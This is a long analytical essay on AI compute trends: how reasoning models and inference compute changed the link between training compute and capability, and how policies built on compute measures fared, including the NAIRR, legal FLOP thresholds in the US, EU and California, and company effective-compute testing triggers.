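The gains were uneven. On MMLU, o1 scored only about three points higher than GPT-4o, whose score already left little room for improvement. Human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

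Later models continued both trends. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was trained with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens to match it. GPT-5, released that August, matched o3 on tests of software engineering and science with about a third as many tokens. Every model that set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index between September 2024 and June 2026 was a reasoning model.

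### What researchers knew before 2022

In its 2018 post on compute, OpenAI noted that most neural-network compute already went to inference. It concluded that companies could redirect some of the chips used for inference to training, so the growth in training runs could continue. It did not discuss using more inference compute on a question to get a better answer.

The omission was reasonable for most systems of the time. An image classifier processes a photograph once, and running it again gives the same answer. AlphaGo Zero, at the top end of OpenAI's trend, was an exception. It learned by reinforcement learning, and it searched through possible continuations before each move, so it could play better by searching for longer.

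*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) had already measured the trade-off between training compute and compute used after training in April 2021. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. The networks were trained with AlphaZero's method, in which a network suggests promising moves and a search program explores where they lead. Training took about 500 GPU-hours in total. Jones then took networks trained with a search of 64 positions per move and had them play with searches of 1 to 512 positions.

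For each tenfold increase in training compute, a player could use about 15 times less compute at play and still be equally strong. If *T* is training compute and *I* is the compute used per move, players of equal strength satisfy

I ∝ T^(−1.18)

where 1.18 is the logarithm of 15 to base 10. A hundredfold increase in training is therefore worth about a 225-fold increase in search. In the other direction, a hundredfold increase in search replaces about a fiftyfold increase in training.

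Training can replace only so much search, because a player must search at least one position per move. If a player searches 64 positions per move, a network of the same size with ten times as much training would need to search only about four to play equally well. Another tenfold increase in training could reduce search by at most a factor of four, and any further benefit would have to come as stronger play.

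Jones had expected inference to need much less compute than training for the same improvement in play, and was surprised that the two traded off so evenly. Jones's explanation is that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise.

The exchange rate also shows how to divide a compute budget between training and play. If a player will make *M* moves over its lifetime, the total compute is *T* + *MI*. For a given strength of play, this is lowest when *T* = 1.18*MI*, or about 54 percent training and 46 percent play. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* similarly argues that a language model developer who can trade one kind of compute for the other at roughly even rates should spend about the same amount on both. A developer with many users should therefore expect to use a lot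 of compute for both training and inference.

Researchers behind the scaling laws knew about this work. Jared Kaplan suggested the experiment that compared training with search, and Jones thanked both him and Danny Hernandez. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve to part of Jones's data and accurately predicted how strength would grow with more search. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar gains from training compute in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago.

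There were signs in language models too. Minerva's record mathematics score in 2022 relied on taking the most common of many answers, and models above a certain size did better when they wrote out their reasoning. Still, a policymaker in 2021 had no good reason to apply an exchange rate from Hex to language models, because most answers from a chatbot can't be checked with certainty, as the result of a game can. The evidence did support a warning that training compute alone might not determine what a model can do.

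### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 after a very large pre-training run. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. That is 86 million to 396 million H100-hours, compared with about 246 million for Grok 4. GPT-5 followed less than six months later and was clearly more capable, although it very likely used less training compute.

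Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the difference by comparing what developers get for their money in pre-training and post-training. Until recently, pre-training most language models took about 100 times as much compute as post-training them. Suppose a company spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. Tripling pre-training would add $400 million, while tripling post-training would add only $4 million. Epoch AI thinks that with the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training became at least as useful as tripling pre-training.

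In Epoch's example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training matches the older $202 million model. This tenfold saving in pre-training varies between benchmarks, and Epoch calls it a rough estimate based on limited data. The saving applies only to the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute, which includes experiments, was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

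OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute for experiments, which are all harder to supply for a larger model. OpenAI was also under pressure from Anthropic, whose smaller models were better at programming. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. OpenAI needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments.

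The same pattern holds across companies. Epoch found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. If training compute had grown fivefold a year, it would have increased by a factor of 56 over that period. The table compares estimates of training compute with scores on the Capabilities Index.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | Index score |
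|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 126 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 139 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | more than GPT-5 | 138 |
| o3 | April 2025 | under 6 × 10^25 | 147 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | less than GPT-4.5 | 150 |

Grok 4 and o3 have the same score, although Grok 4 used at least eight times as much training compute. The compute estimates are uncertain, but an error by a factor of two or three would not remove that gap.

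Training compute still matters when other things are equal. But a total in FLOP counts operations in pre-training and reinforcement learning equally, even when those in reinforcement learning improve the model far more. It also leaves out how long the model reasons before it answers. Epoch AI points out that if a large model generates the training text for a small one, it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one.

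### Did developers return to larger runs in 2026?

Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that companies could not keep increasing post-training compute as quickly as they had been for much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You did not expect the first 10^27 FLOP pre-training run until 2027.

Public evidence is mixed on whether developers had returned to larger models by 2026. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum discussion, includes an estimate that models notably larger than GPT-4 and otherwise up to date appeared only in late 2025, probably beginning with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Yet most of Anthropic's 2026 models, though perhaps not the biggest, used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is under five times the compute used for GPT-4 about three years earlier.

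In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known. Outsiders can't yet tell whether Epoch was right about GPT-6, because they don't have a reliable estimate of its compute. Many of 2026's leading models clearly did not need a larger training run to improve on those of 2025.

### Faster progress on benchmarks

The best score on the Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. At 6 points a year, the best score would have reached only about 146 by June 2026 and would not have reached 162 until 2029.

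The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, so comparing the two shows part of the jump directly. V3 scored 133 in December 2024, and R1 scored 140 less than a month later, a gain that would have taken more than a year at the earlier rate.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data series and checked how well they predicted the rest. On three of the four measures (the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

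The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that differ from those in which developers have been training them. WeirdML also had only about a year of earlier data, so the test could easily have missed a change. Epoch cautions that the other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress in other areas may have sped up less.

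The timing suggests that reasoning models did not cause the whole change. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the acceleration in the Index to April 2024, five months before o1. A commenter in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* made the same point and noted that several models without reasoning were already on the faster trend. Epoch's scores support this. The top score among models without reasoning rose by less than half a point in the year after GPT-4, then by 11 points between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and GPT-4.5 a year later. The average of 6 points a year does not show this change.

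Reasoning models therefore account for some of the faster progress, but other improvements had already begun. Epoch notes that developers adopted longer reasoning, more inference compute and more reinforcement learning, among other changes, within a few months of each other, which makes their effects hard to separate. Better training data and the end of a quiet year after GPT-4 could also have contributed.

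### Ord's case that the gains will become expensive

Ord accepts that reinforcement learning produced impressive results, but argues that developers needed little compute to get them because they were scaling up from almost none. On OpenAI's charts, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises accuracy half as much as a tenfold increase in thinking compute. Going from 20 to 80 percent accuracy takes about 100 times as much thinking, or about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

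Part of the reason is that the model learns little from each attempt in reinforcement learning. It may write thousands of tokens and only be marked right or wrong at the end, whereas in pre-training its prediction of every token is corrected. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training.

Reinforcement learning's inefficiency hardly mattered while it used only a tiny share of total compute. In the table, pre-training compute is set to 1, and reinforcement learning compute increases tenfold from each row to the next.

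| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 450% |

Epoch AI cites an estimate that reinforcement learning compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, a developer would move from the first row to the third in eight months. A chart that xAI showed at Grok 4's launch suggested that it had already reached the third row. If so, only about half of Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP went into pre-training. Ord thought the other leading companies were not far behind, and that they could get perhaps one or two more jumps in ability from reinforcement learning for little extra compute.

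Ord then estimates that reinforcement learning compute would have to grow roughly a millionfold to match the gain from the hundredfold increase in pre-training compute between earlier GPT generations. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing each chip in a 200,000-chip data centre with five data centres of the same size, and using as much electricity as the world uses in five years.

The millionfold figure assumes that a hundredfold increase in training compute is worth about 1,000 times as much inference compute. Ord cites both Jones and a later Epoch AI study for this, but Jones's own rate gives only 225 times. With that rate, Ord's method gives about a 50,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute, a twentieth of the original figure. Even that would take about three months of the world's electricity, so the conclusion still holds.

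A more important difference between Jones's result and Ord's is how much reinforcement learning helped. AlphaZero's training in Hex was reinforcement learning, and ten times as much of it had the same effect as 15 times as much search. For o1, ten times as much reinforcement learning had the same effect as three times as much thinking. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always bring small gains, and their size may depend on the task, the method, or how much the model has already learned from pre-training.

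A company pays to train a model once and can spread that cost across its users, but it pays for inference every time someone uses the model. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier model it probably came from, and found that most of the improvement required chains of reasoning about 30 times longer, which add to the cost of each use. Ord concludes that developers may be losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, and that they will increasingly have to use more time per question to get better results.

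### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on reinforcement learning are limited and that the cost of any given capability falls fast. Both points have merit. Ord's slope comes from charts that one company published for versions of one mathematics exam. Comparing o3 with GPT-5 adds little evidence, because OpenAI has not said how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 had. Ord infers a tenfold increase from the size of GPT-5's improvement over o3, so that improvement can't also confirm the slope.

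Epoch estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a task that becomes 30 times more expensive because of longer reasoning returns to its old price in 6 to 19 months. Cheaper hardware explains only a little of this fall, since AI chip performance per dollar has grown by about 49 percent a year. Most of it must come from smaller models, better software and lower profit margins.

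Falling prices only partly answer Ord's argument, because the newest capabilities are always at the expensive end. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find that the price of a given benchmark score has dropped remarkably fast, but that much of the progress in the best scores has depended on models that cost more to run. A company can soon buy last year's performance cheaply, but it may have to keep paying more for the best available.

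Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes a different objection, that spending on inference can rise because models are doing larger tasks, even if they are no less efficient. Suppose it costs $5 for an AI system to do a one-hour task that would cost $100 in human labour, and $50 for a newer system to do a ten-hour task that would cost $1,000. The newer system uses ten times as much compute, but both cost 5 percent of what a person would. On this view, inference becomes a burden only if AI's gains require a growing fraction of the human cost. That fraction is the better test of whether AI work will pay for itself, though total compute still matters to a company with a limited number of chips.

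In February 2026, in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord expected "a bit of slowdown this year". Ord thought reinforcement learning could still grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and that companies could afford another tenfold increase after that. The Capabilities Index did not slow down. Its record rose from 155 in December 2025 to 162 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year, and newer models have since raised it further.

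This is evidence against the slowdown but not against the argument about cost. Ord had added that scores could keep rising if evaluators simply spent more on running models for each task, because many benchmarks ignore the price. To settle the question, evaluators would have to publish the cost of each result along with the score.

### How much inference compute there is

OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, from the equivalent of about 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training and $1.8 billion on inference, not counting what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. In 2025, the split was roughly even. If inference's share of compute rose from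 about a quarter to half while total capacity more than quadrupled, the compute OpenAI used for inference grew eight- or ninefold in a year.

FLOP counts capture only part of this capacity. To produce each new token, a chip has to read the model's parameters and stored information about the text so far from memory. On long tasks, the speed of memory and of the links between chips often limits output more than arithmetic speed does. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the arithmetic capacity of the same chips had grown only 2.6-fold.

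AI companies now also use a lot of inference in their own research. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate it would grow 4,000-fold in a year, so the growth will have to slow soon. This use also makes research compute harder to separate from inference compute, because a chip that runs a finished model may now be helping to build the next one.

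## How did policies built on the measurements fare?

Governments and companies built three kinds of policy on the measurements: public computing for academic researchers, legal duties for models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and company promises to test models each time effective compute grew by a set factor. The case for public computing was sound, but its funding was tiny compared with what companies spent. The legal thresholds identified the leading models fairly well at first but now miss some of them. Within about two and a half years, the companies stopped using growth in effective compute to decide when to test.

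### What OpenAI asked governments to fund

OpenAI's first request was for more funded PhD places in AI, including places for students from abroad. Clark put the request to Congress in April 2018, a month before the company published its compute trend. The University of California, Berkeley, had admitted 46 of 2,229 applicants to its AI doctorate that year, compared with 13 of 474 in 2011. Clark preferred funding the places directly to increasing research grants, because bigger grants would mean more paperwork for professors.

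In June 2019, Clark told the House science committee that the 300,000-fold growth in compute meant AI might progress faster than people expected, and that the weaknesses of AI systems would grow with compute unless algorithms and governance improved. Clark asked for new money for academic AI research, on top of existing science budgets, and for a government service that would track AI much as forecasters track the weather.

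In the addendum to its 2018 post, OpenAI also asked for more academic funding, and it said in a footnote that it had proposed dedicated computing clusters to the standards institute NIST. Universities and companies would have used the clusters to benchmark AI systems and assess their safety, a narrower purpose than general research.

The case for academic funding did not depend on the 3.4-month doubling time. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that median research spending at American computing departments that grant PhDs rose about 50 percent between 2020 and 2025, or 8 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. The cost of training leading models has been growing about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Universities would have fallen behind even if training costs had grown a quarter as fast.

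### The National AI Research Resource

The main American response was the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). A task force that Congress had set up asked for $2.6 billion over six years, according to Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023). That is $433 million a year for the whole country, about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in 2023.

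The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a two-year pilot in January 2024, mostly using existing machines. CSET calculated that the initial resources could together perform about 3.8 × 10^18 operations per second at full speed, equivalent to 5,000 H100 chips. One supercomputer, Summit, supplied 87.5 percent of this, and its operators planned to shut it down in October 2024.

| Who | When | Capacity in H100 equivalents |
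|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, initial resources | early 2024 | 5,000 |
| The same without Summit | late 2024 | about 600 |
| OpenAI | end of 2023 | 103,000 |
| OpenAI | end of 2025 | 1.7 million |
| Five leading developers together | end of 2025 | 6.1 million |

The pilot could not use its machines all year, because many were already busy with other science. CSET estimated that AI projects received about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP in total, enough to train GPT-3.5 once but only about a seventh of what GPT-4 took. At full speed, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have performed 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP in about 40 minutes.

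When the pilot began, OpenAI had about 20 times its capacity, and by the end of 2025 it had about 350 times the pilot's starting capacity. This comparison slightly overstates OpenAI's advantage, because the pilot later added other resources and OpenAI uses about half of its chips to serve customers, but neither factor accounts for much of the gap.

The NAIRR pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations center in San Diego. The center will run a single national portal, coordinate the organisations that supply computing, and train users. The training fits CSET's 2022 advice that the NAIRR should teach skills as well as provide computers. The award pays for coordination, and at $7 million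 a year it could not buy many chips.

In August 2026, NSF also announced a $100 million programme that will start with 10 regional hubs (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). Brockman testified that OpenAI spent about $30 million on computing in 2017 and projected spending $50 billion in 2026 (Quartz, 2026). The programme's $100 million would pay for about 17 hours of OpenAI's computing at the projected 2026 rate, compared with more than three years at the 2017 rate.

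Access to computing is uneven among universities too. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on NSF's shared national systems between 2014 and 2023. In a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Companies produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024, and Epoch AI identified none from academia.

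Researchers disagree about how much limited access to computing holds academics back. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that papers that used more computing tended to receive more citations, and recommended shared, affordable facilities. But strong research groups attract both citations and the grants that pay for computing, so the correlation does not show how much extra GPUs would help a weaker group. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of papers from leading language-processing conferences, reached a more sceptical conclusion.

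No plausible public budget would let universities train models as large as the companies' biggest, but much useful research needs far less computing power. Porian and colleagues traced the errors in OpenAI's 2020 scaling law using models with at most 901 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues tested a decade of algorithmic progress with networks of at most 29 million. Public computing can support many experiments of this size. A larger NAIRR would not let researchers study the leading models themselves, however, because that also requires access that only the companies can grant.

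### Where the legal lines came from

Laws with compute thresholds rely on another claim in the 2018 post, that the compute used to train a model is the number most likely to correlate with how powerful the model is. The scaling laws later seemed to support this claim.

| Rule | Line | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10^26 FLOP | Report training plans, security measures and safety tests to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
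| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework, January 2025 | 10^26 | Export controls on the parameters of closed models | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | 10^26 | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
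| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | 10^26 | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The executive order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. California's law adds a revenue test, under which a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks.

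Nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4, the most capable model when officials were choosing these numbers, was trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The European threshold of 10^25 was about half of GPT-4's compute and covered the leading models already on the market. The American threshold of 10^26 was about five times GPT-4's compute and covered only future models.

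### How growth erodes a fixed line

If the compute used in the largest training run had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, a model would have crossed the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in the spring of 2024. The first model known to have crossed it was Grok 3, in February 2025, almost a year later.

However, the trend gives about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for February 2025, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3. Before Grok 3, the largest run whose compute outsiders could estimate was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 3 then passed the threshold in a single jump. A smooth trend can predict the size of training runs over several years and still be a year off on when a model will cross a particular threshold.

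President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, four weeks before xAI released Grok 3. While the order was in force, it probably covered companies' ongoing training runs, but no released model was known to exceed its threshold.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the European threshold, and it could not rule out that another 22 were also above it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33, and nine other developers made the rest. Regulators therefore have far fewer developers than models to follow, which is one argument for placing duties on the developer instead of on each model.

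Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how quickly the number of models above each threshold would grow. It estimated the largest training run in each future year from investment, chip prices and training time. It then assumed that other models would be spread below the largest in roughly the same proportions as in the past, and counted those above each threshold.

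| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment levels off | about 10 | 61 |
| Past trends continue | about 30 | 235 |
| Investment booms and spreads to more developers | about 80 | 528 |

These figures count only notable models with a new training run of their own. DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1, for example, count as one because DeepSeek built R1 from V3. A law that counts each released version as a separate model could cover far more.

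Outsiders can't check the figure of 30 for early 2027 because developers disclose too little, but the available evidence suggests a lower number. Epoch's central scenario had the first model above 10^27 FLOP appearing in 2026, but Grok 4 is still the largest known run, at half that size. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models also stayed below 10^26. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is a forecasting question about whether any model will reach 10^27 before June 2027. It would have looked too easy if the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year.

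*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's training-compute threshold by the end of 2028. It also forecast the count for a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. About 14 to 16 new models a year would exceed that threshold, a number a regulator could plan for.

### Should the line go up or down?

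As training compute grows, more models pass a fixed compute threshold each year, which is a reason to raise it. But algorithms also improve, so models below the threshold become more capable, which is a reason to lower it. Epoch cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. After three years, a developer could match the performance that once took 10^26 FLOP with 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the slowest of these rates, or 7 × 10^23 at the fastest.

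A regulator would have to raise the compute threshold roughly fivefold a year to keep covering about the same number of models but, if Ho and colleagues' estimate is right, lower it 2.7-fold a year to keep covering every model above a fixed level of ability. After three years, a threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP would be about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP under the first policy and 5 × 10^24 under the second, a gap of about 2,500-fold. A law that requires a threshold to be kept up to date therefore also needs to specify which of the two goals the threshold is meant to serve.

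Whether a threshold should rise as the most advanced models improve depends on the risk. A rising threshold makes sense if the worry is that those models will do something new and unforeseen. It makes less sense if the worry is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because that ability stays dangerous however many models have it.

California's first attempt at a law, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million. At Grok 4's price per FLOP, 10^26 FLOP cost about $98 million, so the two thresholds nearly coincided in mid-2025. The compute needed to reach the cost threshold rises over time, because $100 million buys about 49 percent more AI chip performance each year. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security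 about smaller ones.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the most careful defence of these rules in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but argue that it is the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look. Compute correlates with ability, and a developer can calculate it before training begins. An outside auditor can check the figure against the chips used and the length of the run. Because large runs are expensive, a threshold also exempts most small companies and academics.

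Other measures lack some of these advantages. Tests of dangerous abilities are closer to what regulators care about, but they are expensive, researchers still disagree about how to do them, and they can only be run on a model that already exists. The number of users is known only after release.

In their scheme, crossing the compute threshold should lead to notification and then to tests. The test results, not compute alone, should decide which precautions the developer has to take. They also want regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures as the technology changes. A threshold used this way can be wrong about many individual models without doing much harm, as long as few dangerous ones fall below it.

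Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that compute thresholds are likely to fail because the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast. Hooker adds that setting a fixed threshold requires predicting which abilities appear at which scale. The paper points to small models that beat much larger ones from a year or so earlier, and to techniques that improve a model after training while adding little to its total compute. Hooker would prefer a threshold that is adjusted to each year's models and forms part of a broader index of risk.

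Both positions favour updating the filter and using extra measures. They disagree mainly about how many risky models it would miss. Heim and Koessler's view held up better in 2024, because the leading general-purpose models did come from very large training runs.

DeepSeek's R1 weakened the case for compute thresholds in January 2025. DeepSeek reported training R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each one. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. Yet R1 scored 140 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same as Grok 3, which used some 140 times as much compute. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, would also fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, though many may still be above the European threshold.

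### Ord's objection from inference

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that training-compute thresholds lose much of their meaning when developers can make a model more capable by increasing inference instead of training. A regulator may know how much compute went into training a model and still not know what it can do, because that also depends on how much compute each user applies to a question. Nobody has shown that language models follow the exchange rate between training and inference compute that Jones measured in Hex. If they did, a hundredfold increase in inference would let a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP match one trained with 10^26.

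Regulators can't fix this by adding the compute used for inference to the total, because a harmless chatbot with a hundred million users would soon pass any threshold, while a dangerous model used by one group for a single project might not.

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) treat heavy inference as one of several ways around a threshold, along with fine-tuning, reusing an existing model and expanding a small model into a larger one. They look for ways to close these gaps and do not think regulators should give up on thresholds. One practical response is to test each model with a generous inference budget, so the results show what a determined user could get out of it.

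Some evidence also suggests that the lower threshold, the EU's 10^25 FLOP of training compute, still works as models use more compute at inference. Epoch AI thinks that o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro probably exceeded it, because their developers likely started from large base models. Extra inference compute seems to help most when the base model is already good. But a good base model can still fall below the EU threshold, as R1's did, so this evidence supports compute thresholds in general more than it supports any particular number.

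Ord's objection is stronger against a law that relies entirely on the threshold. Under the European rules, passing 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which a developer can contest. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its abilities and its number of users. California's definition of a frontier model allows neither kind of exception.

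### Which compute counts

Both surviving kinds of rule count compute beyond pre-training. The European total includes fine-tuning and the compute a developer uses to generate training text with another model. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. Neither counts the compute customers use when they run the finished model.

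Reinforcement learning on Grok 4's scale would therefore count in full, and a developer could not stay under a compute threshold by relabeling half of its training. But the rules weight every operation equally, so when a small amount of reinforcement learning greatly improves a model, the compute total may barely rise.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, far more than almost any outside company would use.

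Developers know how much compute they used to train a model, but outsiders often can't tell whether it was above a legal threshold. Epoch's list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, based on the model's benchmark scores, which is below the American threshold. Epoch's later estimate of the chips and training time implies roughly 1.7 to 8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above it, if the chips ran at the same speed as Grok 4's. A threshold therefore works only if the law requires developers to report their compute or lets officials inspect it.

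The rules also differ in how easily officials can change them. The Commission can amend the European threshold through a delegated act, without passing a new law, and the Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The US executive order let the commerce secretary revise its threshold. In California, only the legislature can change the threshold, though from 2027 a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

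### Company triggers based on effective compute

Raw compute doesn't account for better algorithms, and AI companies tried to address this in their own safety policies by basing triggers on effective compute, which adjusts for them. Such a trigger should respond when a model improves without a larger training run.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to testing for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. It also required tests every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. The tests were meant to leave a safety margin, so that a model that passed would not become dangerous before effective compute had grown about sixfold. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute.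 Google DeepMind's framework, published in May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase.

None of these companies explained why its factor was the right one. The time between tests also depended on how fast algorithms were improving. The table assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year and uses the range of published estimates for algorithmic efficiency.

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Time to double | Time to quadruple |
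|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 7.5× | 4.1 months | 8.3 months |
| 2.7× | 13.5× | 3.2 months | 6.4 months |
| 10× | 50× | 2.1 months | 4.3 months |
| 64× | 320× | 1.4 months | 2.9 months |

The same promise could mean testing every three months or every eight months. A company can measure its own progress more precisely than outsiders can, but the result can still depend heavily on which reference model it chooses.

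Anthropic originally planned to track effective compute through measures such as loss on a test set. Loss predicts particular abilities poorly, and a sixfold margin in effective compute would not reliably give warning of a jump like the one in GPT-3's arithmetic. Post-training made the problem worse, since it can greatly improve a model's reasoning without making it much better at predicting ordinary text.

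Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an early test of the policy. When Anthropic released it in June 2024, the company said it was more capable than Claude 3 Opus but had not reached the fourfold trigger, so the full set of tests was not required. Anthropic ran safety tests anyway. Epoch estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and Claude 3 Opus with 1.6 × 10^25, a ratio of 2.3. Because Epoch inferred both figures from benchmark scores, the ratio is a rough measure of effective compute, and it supports Anthropic's statement. But such estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, so an outsider could not have confirmed that the ratio was below four.

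In October 2024, Anthropic changed its policy to require a full assessment when automated tests in risky subjects showed a gain equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and related methods had accumulated. The company kept effective compute as the name of the unit, but it now measured abilities and converted the result into compute.

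OpenAI removed its doubling rule in April 2025. Its second framework applies to new frontier models that the company plans to release, to AI agents (including internal ones) that substantially extend what its systems can do, and to smaller updates that prove unexpectedly capable. Google DeepMind also dropped its sixfold figure that year. Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026 relies on risk reports published every three to six months instead of a compute trigger.

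The new rules fit the evidence better, because recent gains have often come without larger training runs. They also leave more to the companies' judgement. OpenAI, for example, decides what counts as a substantial increase, and outsiders have no numerical threshold to check that decision against.

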